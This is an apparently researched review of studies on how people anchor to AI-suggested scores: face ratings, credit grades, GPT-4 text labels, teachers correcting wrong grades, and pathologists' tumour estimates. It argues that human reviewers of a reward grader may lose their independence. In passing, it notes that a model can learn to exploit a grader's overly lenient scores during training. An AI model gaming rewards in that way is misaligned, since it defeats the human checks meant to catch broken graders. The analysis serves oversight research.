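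**Numeric priming** is a simpler account. Seeing a number makes it come to mind more easily, so it influences the next number the person produces. The number's meaning shouldn't matter, so a running time of 9 seconds would influence the engineer about as much as a score of 9, and telling her that the grader was worthless would make no difference. The weak effects of incidental numbers and numbers from other dimensions are hard to reconcile with priming as a general explanation of anchoring.

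A third possibility is that people **infer that the number is informative**. The reviewer assumes that a grader wouldn't give a 9 without a reason, so she revises her opinion. If so, a score should influence her more when she trusts the grader, and not at all when she is certain the score is worthless. Diagnostic anchors and non-random prices do have larger effects, which supports this idea. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Hütter and Fiedler found that people also moved toward arbitrary numbers, though less than toward advice.

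A related theory, the "attitudinal" theory, treats an anchor as a persuasive message whose effect depends on the credibility of its source and on how carefully people think about it. The results of *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* fit this theory less well than they fit the adjustment theory, even though the anchor's diagnosticity mattered. People may consider how informative a number seems without treating it as an argument.

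The fourth explanation is **selective recall of fitting evidence**, the theory that Englich, Mussweiler and Strack used to explain the lawyers' sentences. In a reward check, it predicts that a 9 would make the engineer think of an answer's merits, such as a clear structure or a correct dosage, and that a low score would make her think of its faults. The grader's score would influence her written comments as well as her rating, so an organisation couldn't use the comments as an independent check on the rating. Priming, by contrast, would change her rating without changing her view of the answer.

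Support for this theory has weakened since Harris and colleagues failed to reproduce one of its main findings. The theory predicts stronger anchoring when people explicitly compare their judgment with the anchor. In the legal studies, making this comparison had no effect in one column of the table and an apparent but non-significant effect in the other. The results of the experiment with 1,968 people also fit the theory relatively poorly. They fit better with insufficient adjustment and with "noise" accounts, in which anchors have more influence when people's own judgments are less precise.

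### Testing the adjustment model

If people adjust away from an anchor step by step, stopping them early should leave their estimates closer to it. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction in four preregistered studies with 898 participants in total.

In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint of about half or twice the true length. Some had two minutes for a list of 30 rivers, and the others had as long as they liked. The analysis used only the first six rivers, which even hurried participants had time to answer. Estimates were 1,629 km higher after high anchors than after low ones with the time limit, and 1,507 km higher without it. The difference between the two groups was far from statistically significant.

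In the fourth study, 368 people answered three of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, including one about the top speed of a house cat, after seeing a high or low figure described as another participant's answer. Some had seven seconds to respond once the figure disappeared. They took 4.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.9 for the others. Anchoring was strong in both groups, and the time limit didn't significantly change it.

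The other two studies used different response formats, and the usual anchoring effect disappeared. In one, 290 people had between 4 and 22 seconds to estimate the distance between two cities by clicking on a line with the anchor marked on it. They moved too far from the anchor, so high anchors led to lower estimates than low anchors. In the other, 60 people briefly saw a grid of the letters "b" and "d" and chose between two possible counts of the "b"s. A hint that made the wrong answer closer to the anchor didn't significantly increase mistakes, with or without time pressure.

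This evidence does not establish that reviewers should rate answers with a slider. The hints in the city study also indicated whether the true distance was above or below the anchor, which may have encouraged people to overshoot, whereas a grader's score doesn't indicate a direction. Röseler and colleagues report that a further, unpublished study of response formats was inconclusive.

Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. This is good evidence against a model in which people move steadily away from an anchor until a deadline interrupts them. It is weaker evidence against adjustment in general, because people under pressure might adjust faster. Röseler and colleagues want to discard the current model but still consider adjustment the most promising basis for a theory. They suggest people may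 move back and forth, overshooting and then returning, so extra time wouldn't necessarily take them further from the anchor.

By contrast, the finding that cognitive load increases anchoring suggests that mental effort helps people adjust away from an anchor, since a distracted person should have less capacity to adjust. But Röseler and colleagues also cite failed attempts to replicate earlier findings on what strengthens or weakens anchoring, and they discuss cognitive load as a factor that may not affect its strength. The evidence is too mixed to show that giving reviewers more time or fewer distractions would reduce anchoring. Doing so is still a good idea because they might read the answers more carefully.

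### Where a grader's score fits

No theory explains all of these results, so the best way to predict how reviewers will respond to a grader's score is to compare it with the numbers that have had strong or weak effects.

An automated grader's score resembles the strong anchors in most respects. It is about the answer under review and usually contains some information about that answer's quality. It is on the same scale as the reviewer's rating, so she can adopt it without conversion. She also can't treat it as an incidental number, because her task is to decide whether it is right.

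Two features could make the effect smaller. On a ten-point scale, a wrong score can't be as far from the right one as a plaintiff's demand for millions can be from a reasonable award. Expert reviewers may also have a fairly precise rating in mind before the score can influence them. These features limit how many points a rating is likely to move, but the score is still more like a plaintiff's demand or a house's listing price than an access code or the spin of a wheel, because people have good reason to consult it and it can be wrong.

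## Lay raters shown an AI's score for beauty and age

In *Beauty is in the AI of the Beholder*, Rhue (2019) had online workers rate faces with an AI's score on the screen. Some rated beauty, a matter of opinion, and others estimated age, which has a right answer. The lawyers, scientists and estate agents in the earlier experiments had not seen machine-generated numbers.

### Twenty-six photographs and five conditions

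The photographs showed 26 contestants in the 2018 Miss America pageant. Face++, a commercial face-recognition program, scored each contestant's beauty from 0 to 100 and estimated her age. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then rated beauty from 1 to 10 or guessed the age in years. Some saw the AI's score or age estimate and others did not. A third group guessing ages saw both the AI's estimate and its average error across all the photographs. The experiment had five conditions, with no matching third group for beauty because nobody can calculate an error for an opinion.

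Each condition produced 130 ratings, five for each photograph. The table gives beauty on the AI's 100-point scale.

| Task | What raters saw | Average rating | Median rating | Average distance from the AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | No score | 70.5 | 70 | 13.8 |
| Beauty | AI's score | 73.9 | 70 | 10.0 |
| Age | No score | 34.6 | 29.5 | 6.3 |
| Age | AI's score | 34.9 | 30 | 3.9 |
| Age | AI's score and its average error | 40.6 | 31 | Not reported |

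The average ages are well above the medians, so a few workers must have given extreme answers. In Rhue's main comparison of the first two age groups, the averages are 30.0 and 30.9, which apparently exclude those answers.

The AI overestimated the contestants' ages by 9.6 years on average. It also seemed to treat darker skin less favourably. For each step toward the dark end of a six-step skin-tone scale, its beauty score fell by 1.7 points and its age estimate rose by 1.5 years. With only 26 photographs, neither trend was significant at the usual 5% level.

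### What raters would have said without the score

Raters who saw the AI's beauty score rated 6.1 points below it on average. The calibration group, which saw no score, averaged 9.6 points below the AI's, and the other raters would probably have done the same if they hadn't seen it. Showing the score therefore closed 3.5 points of the 9.6-point gap, a share of 0.36. Because there were so few ratings, the 95% confidence interval for this share is wide, from about 0.05 to 0.67.

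The no-score group also helps show whether the AI's bias spread to the raters. Without the AI's score, raters gave darker-skinned contestants slightly lower beauty ratings, by 0.6 points per step of skin tone, which could easily be chance. With the score, the difference was 3.2 points per step. Rhue concludes that anchoring passed the AI's bias on to the raters.

Anchoring can explain only a small part of that increase. Raters who move part of the way toward the AI's scores should end up with a bias between their own 0.6 points per step and the AI's 1.7. Moving 0.36 of the way would give about 1.0. The observed bias of 3.2 is nearly twice the AI's, so chance or some other process must have contributed. The concern is still reasonable, because a grader that favours long answers, for instance, would pull reviewers' scores for those answers upward.

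### Were raters less influenced on age?

Rhue reports that raters anchored on the AI's score for beauty but not for age, and suggests that they could tell the AI was bad at estimating age. Raters had their own evidence about age, since people see faces and learn their ages throughout their lives. Those who worked alone were off by 8.0 years on average, and the AI was off by 9.6.

However, the table contradicts this conclusion. Showing raters the AI's age estimate reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's from 6.3 years to 3.9, a fall of 39%. For beauty, the gap fell by 28%. If every rater moved the same fraction of the way toward the AI's score, that fraction would be 39% for age and 28% for beauty. If the ratings are independent, both falls are too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between them could be due to chance.

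The two conclusions differ because Rhue's test for age used signed differences, in which guesses above and below the AI's estimate cancel out. Suppose two people guess 24 and 36 on their own, then change their guesses to 28 and 32 after seeing the AI's estimate of 30. The average signed difference is zero before and after, even though each person has moved two thirds of the way to the estimate. For beauty, Rhue also tested the absolute distance, which would have detected this movement.

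Comparing average guesses is also a weak test of whether people followed the AI. Its average estimate was only 1.6 years above that of people working alone, so even if everyone had adopted its estimates, the average guess would have risen too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

A larger experiment also suggests that people move toward an AI's estimate of age. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, recruited 1,058 people to guess ages from photographs. People working alone were off by 10.0 years on average, while those who saw an AI's estimate were off by 8.4, almost the same as the AI's own 8.5. Among accurate guesses on photographs where the AI did badly, those made with its help were 1.1 years further from the truth than those made alone. This comparison is imperfect because it left out any guess that the AI had pulled too far from the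 truth to count as accurate.

Chu and colleagues also asked people how they had used the AI. Of the 75 most accurate participants, 28% said they started from its estimate, 22% said they made their own guess first and then adjusted it, and 10% said they ignored the AI.

How hard an item is to judge may affect anchoring more than whether it has a right answer. A pageant contestant's age has a right answer, but it is hard to guess when she is in full make-up. *The Anchoring Effect, Algorithmic Fairness, and the Limits of Information Transparency*, which studied people labelling emotions in faces, found weaker anchoring on easier recognition tasks. This fits the "noise" accounts of anchoring.

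Another possibility, especially for beauty, is that the raters learned how generously to use the scale from the AI's scores, which averaged 80. Nobody had told them what separates a 7 from an 8. A rater who moved from 7 to 8 for this reason wouldn't have changed her opinion of the face. Reviewers could do the same with a grader's scores if their instructions don't define the points on the scale.

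*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research indicating that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks, which would suggest the opposite pattern from Rhue's. But people can move toward a number without wanting to rely on it, as Hütter and Fiedler's participants did.

### Telling raters about the AI's error

Rhue concludes that raters who learned the AI's average error gave its estimates less weight and became more accurate. The evidence for this is weak. The analysis measured how far guesses were from the contestants' true ages, not from the AI's estimates, so it didn't directly test whether raters gave those estimates less weight. In the simplest version of the analysis, telling raters the average error improved accuracy by only 0.27 years, with a standard error of 0.67.

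A more detailed version found that telling raters the AI's average error made them more accurate on photographs where the AI was off by less than about 11 years and less accurate where it was off by more. Their mistakes followed the AI's mistakes more closely once they knew its average error. If they had discounted the AI, this link should have weakened.

The information was also hard to use because an average error of 9.6 years doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. Raters who knew the estimates were too high could have subtracted 9.6 years from each one and come much closer to the true ages. Instead, the median guess rose from 30 to 31.

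Two other experiments had discouraging results. In Chu and colleagues' study, some participants saw misleading heat maps of the parts of the photograph that the AI had supposedly used. Adding a statement of the AI's accuracy made no significant difference to how closely they followed the AI. In the emotion study, the labellers received information about how fairly the AI scored different groups. They did not selectively discount its scores where it was unfair, and some evidence suggests that the information made their own labels less consistent.

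### Credit ratings and the distance to the advice

In *When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, Lee, Woo and colleagues set a task that takes longer than judging a photograph and involves weighing several kinds of evidence. Business students in South Korea rated the creditworthiness of 30 companies from 1 (best) to 20, using 18 facts about each, such as its assets and annual sales. They rated ten companies in each of three sessions over about two months. The AI had the same facts, and its typical error was about 2.5 grades.

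Participants first made their own estimate, then saw the AI's. Only those who agreed to accept the advice and change their estimate could revise it. The first experiment had 122 participants. The second had 135, who also saw the company's credit score from the previous year before making their first estimate.

Participants chose to revise their estimates in about a third of cases. In the first experiment, each additional grade between their estimate and the AI's made them about 7 percentage points more likely to revise. Among those who revised, the share of the gap they closed fell as the gap grew, but only by 0.002 per grade. Lee and colleagues conclude that people remain anchored to their own first estimates, especially when the advice is far from those estimates.

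That conclusion needs care because the smaller share applies only to people who had already decided to revise their ratings. If 20% of people revise when the AI is two grades away, and they move halfway, the average movement across everyone is 0.2 × 0.5 × 2, or 0.2 grades. At six grades away, about 48% would revise and would still move almost halfway, for an average of about 1.4 grades. The average weight of advice would rise from 0.10 to 0.24.

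Using whole grades also inflates the share at short distances, because someone only one grade from the AI can't choose a grade in between. The share would therefore tend to fall with distance even if people's attitude to the advice stayed the same.

In a reward check, then, a reviewer who rates before seeing the grader's score may keep that rating when the two are close and reconsider it when they are far apart. The largest disagreements, which are the main warning sign of a broken grader, would then shrink the most.

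An AI's scores may also influence people gradually, with practice. *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) expanded the work to six studies and found that people's first estimates grew more similar to the AI's advice over time. They were probably learning something useful, since the AI was more accurate than they were and they saw how well they had done after each session. But a reviewer who has seen hundreds of a grader's scores might also learn to rate like the grader, which would make her blind ratings less independent than they look.

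### What a second anchor did

Showing participants the previous year's credit score as a second anchor weakened the link between distance and willingness to revise, from 7 percentage points per grade to 5. It also made the share of the distance covered fall faster, by 0.014 per grade instead of 0.002. The faster fall surprised Lee and colleagues, who had expected the second anchor to weaken both relationships. The size of the change is uncertain because the figures come from separate experiments with different participants.

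How close the second number is to the AI's advice seems to matter more than whether a second number is shown at all. *The Confidence Equation*, the researchers' own summary of the six studies, published by the Journal of Management Studies, reports that participants were much more likely to follow the AI when the previous year's score was close to its advice. When the two disagreed, participants relied on their own judgment. A reviewer who sees matching scores from two graders might likewise treat the match as confirmation, even though graders built on similar models can make the same mistake.

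Even conflicting advice doesn't necessarily help people judge better. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative with an AI's help. Adding a second opinion to every review made people less likely to accept the AI's mistakes but more likely to reject its correct answers, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly. The results were similar whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI.

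Showing people a second number does not necessarily make them rely more on their own view. In a forecasting game with 69 participants, people who saw recommendations from two AIs put only about a third of the weight on their first forecast (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*).

### The closest match to rating a model's answer

Rating beauty resembles a reward check in that raters give a whole number on a short scale, the machine's score is already on the screen, and no outside fact settles who is right. But an answer to a medical question also contains claims that a reviewer can verify, such as a dosage, so checking it is also partly like estimating age. Credit rating comes closer to weighing different kinds of evidence, though its participants committed to an estimate before they saw the AI's.

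Labelling text is even closer to grading, because it involves reading a passage and applying written criteria. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had online workers label 200 excerpts from community conversations about vaccines and health with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw labels suggested by the language model GPT-4.

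Without suggestions, a majority of workers chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the software displayed the suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' labels to grade GPT-4. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Showing reviewers a grader's scores during a reward check could make the grader look better in the same way.

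Carelessness doesn't obviously explain the result. Workers who saw suggestions did not finish faster than those who didn't, and they failed simple comprehension questions about as often. They also reported more confidence in their answers.

Majority voting probably magnified the effect. If each of five people independently has a 45% chance of choosing a label, at least three will choose it 41% of the time. Raising each person's chance to 70% raises the majority's to 84%. Suggestions can also make a panel look more reliable, because its members agree more often. All five workers chose 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 38% when the software highlighted them in advance.

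## Teachers checking wrong grades labelled as AI or human

Most participants in the earlier face-rating and text-labelling experiments were online workers, whereas teachers grade work for a living. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a wrong grade attached. They told some teachers that the grade came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI. The grade was the same either way, so the experiment tests whether teachers correct an AI's mistake less readily than a colleague's.

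### The checklist and the wrong grade

Each teacher saw one five-part exercise in their own subject. A checklist showed which parts the student had got right. The suggested grade was always 5 out of 10, and the researchers made it wrong by changing the student's answers. In the harsh version, four parts were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggested grade was three points too low. In the lenient version, only one part was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggested grade was three points too high. Teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved, from 0 to 10.

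The checklist made this much easier than ordinary marking, since a teacher only had to count the correct parts and double the total. Goulas and colleagues made it easy on purpose, because if the right grade is obvious, a difference between the two labels should reflect teachers' reluctance to overrule one source rather than their failure to spot the error. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well teachers find mistakes that nobody has marked for them. The stakes were also low, since no real student's grade depended on the survey, which the median teacher finished in 7.2 minutes.

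### How much of the error remained

The main measure was the absolute gap between the teacher's grade and the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and a teacher who corrected it completely had a gap of 0. Dividing the average gap by 3 gives the approximate share of the error that remained.

| Error in the suggested grade | Fair grade | Label | Average gap (points) | Share of the error remaining |
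|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | Human | 1.384 | 46% |
| Too harsh | 8 | AI | 1.584 | 53% |
| Too lenient | 2 | Human | 1.930 | 64% |
| Too lenient | 2 | AI | 1.813 | 60% |

The shares are approximate because an absolute gap doesn't show whether a grade was too high or too low. In the harsh version, a teacher who gave a 6 and a teacher who gave a 10 were both 2 points from the fair grade, although the first had corrected a third of the error and the second had overcorrected. A gap can also exceed the original error. A teacher who gave the weak work an 8 had a gap of 6, or 200% of the error.

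Goulas and colleagues repeated the analysis with signed gaps, and again without the teachers who had overshot the fair grade. Neither change altered the estimated effect of the label much. These checks support the comparison between the AI and human labels, but the percentages are still not exact measures of how much teachers corrected.

A gap of 1.384 could mean that nearly every teacher gave a 6 or a 7, or that 46% left the 5 unchanged and the rest gave an 8. An average weight of advice is ambiguous in the same way. The article's description of the grades doesn't make clear which happened. It cites clusters of teachers at "the benchmark grade" as evidence of strong anchoring, but elsewhere it uses "benchmark" for the fair grade. A cluster at the fair grade would mean that many teachers had fully corrected the error.

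### Where the 22% comes from

The article's headline result is that harsh errors left a 22% larger gap when the grades were labelled as AI. The averages in the table differ by 0.200 points, or only 14% of 1.384. The 22% comes from a regression that estimates the difference at 0.300 points. It compares teachers in the same county and subject area, and adjusts for characteristics such as age, education and how generously they graded a sample exercise at the start of the survey. Adjusting only for county and subject area gives 0.264 points, or 19%.

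Adjusting is legitimate even in a randomized experiment, because randomly assigned groups still differ somewhat by chance. But it usually makes an estimate more precise without changing it much, and here it raised the estimate by half. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted figure runs from 0.104 to 0.496 points, or about 8% to 36%, which includes the raw 14%. The AI label probably made a difference in the harsh version, but the size of that difference is uncertain.

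If every teacher either left the 5 or corrected it to an 8, a difference of 0.3 points would mean that one teacher in ten left an AI's grade alone but would have corrected a colleague's. A difference of 0.2 would mean one in fifteen. Both differences are small compared with the 1.384 points that remained when teachers thought a colleague had given the grade.

### The missing group without a grade

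The experiment can't show that the 5 pulled teachers about halfway toward it, because every teacher saw the 5. There was no calibration group that graded the work without a suggestion, like the unassisted raters in Rhue's experiment. For the same reason, the experiment can't measure over-reliance.

Teachers might have missed the fair grade even without seeing a wrong one. Some may have thought that a student with one correct part out of five deserved a few points for effort. In comments at the end of the survey, several teachers wrote that they consider illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances when they grade. Such generosity would raise grades in both versions, bringing them closer to 8 for good work and further from 2 for poor work, which could explain why the lenient errors left larger gaps.

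Combining the two versions removes this kind of generosity. If few teachers went past the fair grade or to the far side of the 5, the averages under the human label were about 6.62 for the good work and 3.93 for the poor work. These averages are 2.69 points apart, while the fair grades are 6 apart. If teachers moved the same fraction of the way from the fair grade toward the 5 in both versions, that fraction was 1 − 2.69 ÷ 6, or 0.55. The same calculation for the AI label gives 0.57.

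A pull of 0.55 would be stronger than most of the anchoring indices from lawyers and estate agents, even though this task had an obvious right answer. Factors other than the suggested 5 may have contributed, such as a dislike of giving very high or very low grades, which would also have brought the two averages closer together. The comparison between 0.55 and 0.57 is more reliable, since such habits should affect both labels equally. Averaged over harsh and lenient errors, the label made almost no difference to how close teachers stayed to the suggested grade.

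The original registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), describes a study with 600 participants and two labels. The planned outcome was how close teachers' grades were to the first grader's. The public entry doesn't mention the fairness gap or separate analyses of harsh and lenient errors. Researchers often refine a plan for good reasons, but the asymmetry between harsh and lenient errors deserves less confidence than a prediction registered in advance.

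### Harsh errors against lenient ones

In the lenient version, the adjusted difference between the labels was −0.108 points, meaning the gap was slightly smaller when teachers thought the grade came from an AI. The 95% confidence interval (−0.627 to 0.412) includes 0.300, the estimate for harsh errors, so the experiment doesn't rule out an equally large AI effect on lenient errors.

A better test is whether the label's effect differed between the two versions. Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference in a model that combines all the teachers. The separate estimates are less convincing. They differ by 0.408 points, and if they are independent, their confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.28 for that difference. The difference is then about one and a half standard errors, short of the usual threshold for significance. The combined model may handle the counties and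 controls differently, but a result that depends on such choices needs replication.

A simpler explanation than special deference to harsh AI grades is that the AI label made teachers a little stricter. In both versions, teachers who saw the label gave lower grades on average, by about 0.20 points for the good work and 0.12 for the poor work. Stricter grading would put their grades further from 8 and closer to 2, which is what happened, even if they didn't trust the AI more when it was harsh. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need both a group that graded without any suggestion and suggested grades above and below the fair grade for the same piece of work.

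Teaching assistants in another study had more trouble with lenient errors. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a trial in a large university course, had assistants check an AI's judgment of whether student writing met each criterion. They found it easy to correct the AI when it wrongly marked a criterion as unmet, but harder to notice when it had wrongly marked one as met.

The two results can both be right because the tasks were different. The assistants had to find the AI's errors themselves. When an AI marks something as missing, an assistant can find it in the text and overrule the AI, but when it marks everything as present, nothing prompts a search. The checklist already showed the Greek teachers what was wrong, so their experiment measured whether people act on an error they can see.

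A reward check usually requires both. Scores that are too high are the most worrying errors because a model can learn to exploit them during training. The Greek experiment offers only limited reassurance about these errors, since teachers left roughly 60% of the lenient error in place whichever label they saw. An engineer checking a medical answer has no checklist of its mistakes, so her situation is closer to the teaching assistants'.

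### Which teachers deferred to the AI

For harsh errors, the AI label had a larger estimated effect on some teachers than on the sample as a whole.

| Group | Extra gap under the AI label, harsh version (points) |
|---|---|
| All teachers | 0.300 |
| Under 51 | 0.463 |
| Master's degree or doctorate | 0.442 |
| Humanities teachers | 0.533 |
| High self-rated technological literacy | 0.486 |
| Men | 0.394 |
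| Women | 0.260 |

The effect was small and not significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, those in science and mathematics, and those who rated their technological literacy lower. In the lenient version, it wasn't significant in any group.

Monash University's press release, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, said that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The article, however, notes that the confidence intervals overlap for some comparisons, including the one by age, and advises caution about differences between the groups. An effect can be significant in one group but not in another even when the difference between the two effects is not significant.

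The difference by age could easily be due to chance. The effect was 0.463 points for teachers under 51 and 0.300 overall. About half of the teachers were under 51, so the effect for the others was about 0.14, or around 0.33 points lower. The overall estimate has a standard error of about 0.1, so the difference between two halves of the sample would have a standard error of about 0.2. The researchers also compared teachers by experience, location, time abroad and several other characteristics, which makes it more likely that a difference of this size would appear by chance.

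The technology result is also less striking than it sounds. Teachers rated their own technological literacy from −5 to 5, and the median was 4. If the researchers divided the sample at the median, many teachers in the lower group still thought they were good with technology. The ratings also measure confidence, since nobody tested the teachers' skills.

The larger effect among humanities teachers is plausible because their grading usually involves more judgment, and people tend to anchor more when they are less sure of the answer. But they had the same kind of checklist as the other teachers in this experiment. The difference might reflect habits from ordinary marking, or it might be chance.

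### Did harshness make the AI look competent?

After grading, teachers rated the AI or human said to have given the 5 on ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and how well they understood the reasons for the grade. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the label's effect runs through a given perception. They attribute 73% of the effect in the harsh version to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility.

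These percentages add up to 120% because the analysis examined each perception separately. Teachers who thought a grader was capable usually also thought it was responsible, so the two figures overlap. The 73% is the 0.218 points attributed to ability divided by the main estimate of 0.300. Dividing by the mediation analysis's own total of 0.342 would give 64%.

A more serious problem is the direction of the effect. The part that runs through ability is the product of two numbers:

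indirect effect = (change in perceived ability when the label is AI) × (change in the gap for each extra point of perceived ability)

The product is positive in the harsh version. Goulas and colleagues interpret this to mean that the AI label raised perceived ability and that teachers deferred more to a grader they thought able. But they also report that teachers rated algorithms as less able than humans in both versions. If that makes the first number negative, the second must be negative too, and teachers who thought better of the grader would have deferred to it less and corrected it more. The control variables might have reversed the sign of the first number, but the researchers don't explain how their two statements fit together.

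The ratings offer little support for Megalokonomou's suggestion, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, that people mistake an AI's strictness for competence. Teachers' opinion of the algorithm didn't change between the harsh and lenient versions, while their opinion of the human colleague did. They rated the AI as less able than the colleague, but by a smaller margin in the harsh version, which suggests that harshness lowered their opinion of the colleague and not of the AI. Averaged over both labels, teachers rated harsh graders as less able than lenient ones, at 0.67 against 1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5.

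Perhaps, then, teachers penalised a colleague for harshness and corrected that grade more readily, but expected a machine to be harsh. This explanation fits the ratings better, but the order of the questions makes it hard to test. Teachers rated the grader only after entering their own grade, so that decision could have shaped their opinion. Those who had left the 5 unchanged had a reason to call the grader able, since otherwise they would be admitting that they had approved a bad grade, while those who had just corrected it had fresh evidence that the grader was wrong.

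Asking about perceptions first would have caused a different problem because the questions might have influenced the grades, so Goulas and colleagues asked them after the grading. They describe the mediation results as suggestive and propose that future experiments vary the evidence of a grader's reliability, such as its record of accuracy. Researchers could assign that evidence at random before teachers grade, to test whether believing a grader is competent changes how much people correct it.

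Low trust evidently doesn't guarantee careful checking. Teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade (−1.03 on the same scale). Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that the contrast between these attitudes and teachers' behaviour was the study's most surprising finding. Two survey studies by Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, similarly found that AI advice persuaded people as strongly as human advice did, even though they trusted the AI less.

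### The follow-up with a group that sees no AI grade

The researchers have since planned an experiment that includes the missing group, teachers who grade without an AI suggestion. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) describes a survey with this group and two others, one that sees a suggested grade and one that sees the same grade with a short explanation. The researchers hoped to recruit 1,500 teachers and planned to vary the accuracy of the AI's suggestion in some of the exercises. Comparing teachers who saw a wrong grade with those who saw none would measure how much the wrong grade influenced teachers' grading, which the first experiment couldn't do.

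The trial was due to end in January 2026, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026. The registry entry lists the experiment as unfinished and links to no paper. *AI blind spot*, published in August, discusses the team's future projects but reports no findings from the trial.

Two other registered experiments could help. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) planned to have 3,000 teachers mark real handwritten work. A third would have no AI, a third would have an ordinary chatbot, and the rest would have an assistant designed to give either fair or harsh guidance. This could show whether harsh guidance lowers grades compared with no guidance. But the experiment has no deliberately lenient assistant, so it can't retest the contrast between harsh and lenient errors.

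*Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes the other experiment, which involves an eight-week course for teachers. Some participants would spend the last three weeks learning to check AI output, and others learning about unrelated digital tools. All would grade exercises with AI suggestions of varying strictness before, during and after the course. No results appear to have been reported from either experiment, although both were due to finish by July 2026.

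## Pathologists shown an AI's tumour cell percentage

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts estimated it again for the same images, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen. The first round provides a baseline that the study of Greek teachers lacked, because those teachers never graded without a suggestion.

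### Twenty images judged twice

The tumour cell percentage is the share of cells in a sample that are cancerous. Laboratories use it to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. Counting cells takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate the percentage by eye, and they often disagree. *Automated tumor analysis for molecular profiling in lung cancer* reports that two experienced pathologists differed by more than 20 percentage points on 51 of 136 slides. In the most extreme case, one estimate was 90% and the other 30%.

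Of the 28 experts, 25 were pathologists, and 15 had more than 15 years' experience. The AI was a working program that finds and classifies cells. The researchers had trained it on one collection of breast cancer images, but the experiment also used images from two other collections. As a result, the program was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The correct percentages came from cell labels supplied with the images. In each round, the experts judged ten images at their own pace and had a 10-second countdown for each of the other ten.

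Unlike the participants in most advice studies, the pathologists had given their first estimates two weeks earlier and probably didn't remember them, so they were in much the same position as an engineer who opens a record with the grader's score already showing.

### The weights on the two estimates

Rosbach and colleagues used regression to predict each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's:

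final estimate ≈ 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

Suppose a pathologist first says 20% and the AI's estimate is 40%. Without its constant and its adjustment for each expert, the equation predicts a final estimate of 0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 40, or 28.6%. Raising the AI's estimate by 20 points, to 60%, raises the prediction by 8.8 points, to 37.4%. Because the two weights add up to almost 1, the 0.44 works like a weight of advice.

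Rosbach and colleagues call this a moderate anchoring effect, but much of it could be a reasonable response to the AI's estimate, which was closer to the truth than the expert's own first estimate in 297 cases and further from it in 234. The best weight for each of two equally reliable, independent sources is 0.5, so the experts may even have given the AI slightly too little weight.

Besides the AI's percentage, the screen marked the cells the AI had detected and showed example images to explain its reasoning. A pathologist who saw that she had overlooked a cluster of tumour cells had good reason to change her estimate, and one who saw that the AI had mislabelled ordinary cells had reason to ignore it. The 0.44 therefore measures the influence of the whole display, and the percentage alone might have had less influence.

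Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can also increase trust without improving judgment. In an exploratory analysis, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied on an AI more when it explained its predictions, and that much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong.

### Mistakes corrected and mistakes introduced

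The experts were more accurate with the AI. Their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. Everyone did the unaided round first, though, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the images a second time.

To count the cases in which the AI misled people, Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% tumour cells as the true percentage. That threshold is the minimum for one common method of DNA sequencing. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation. An underestimate can lead to an unnecessary second biopsy, according to *Estimating Tumor Proportion in Smear Slides for Reliable Molecular Analysis*.

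In 38 of the 560 assisted judgments, an expert moved from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also was. In 29 others, the AI was right and an expert moved from the wrong side to the correct one. Together, these changes put nine more judgments on the wrong side, even though the average error fell. The split between 38 and 29 is well within what chance would produce if both kinds of change were equally likely, so it isn't evidence that the AI did net harm at the threshold. But the lower average error brought no visible benefit there.

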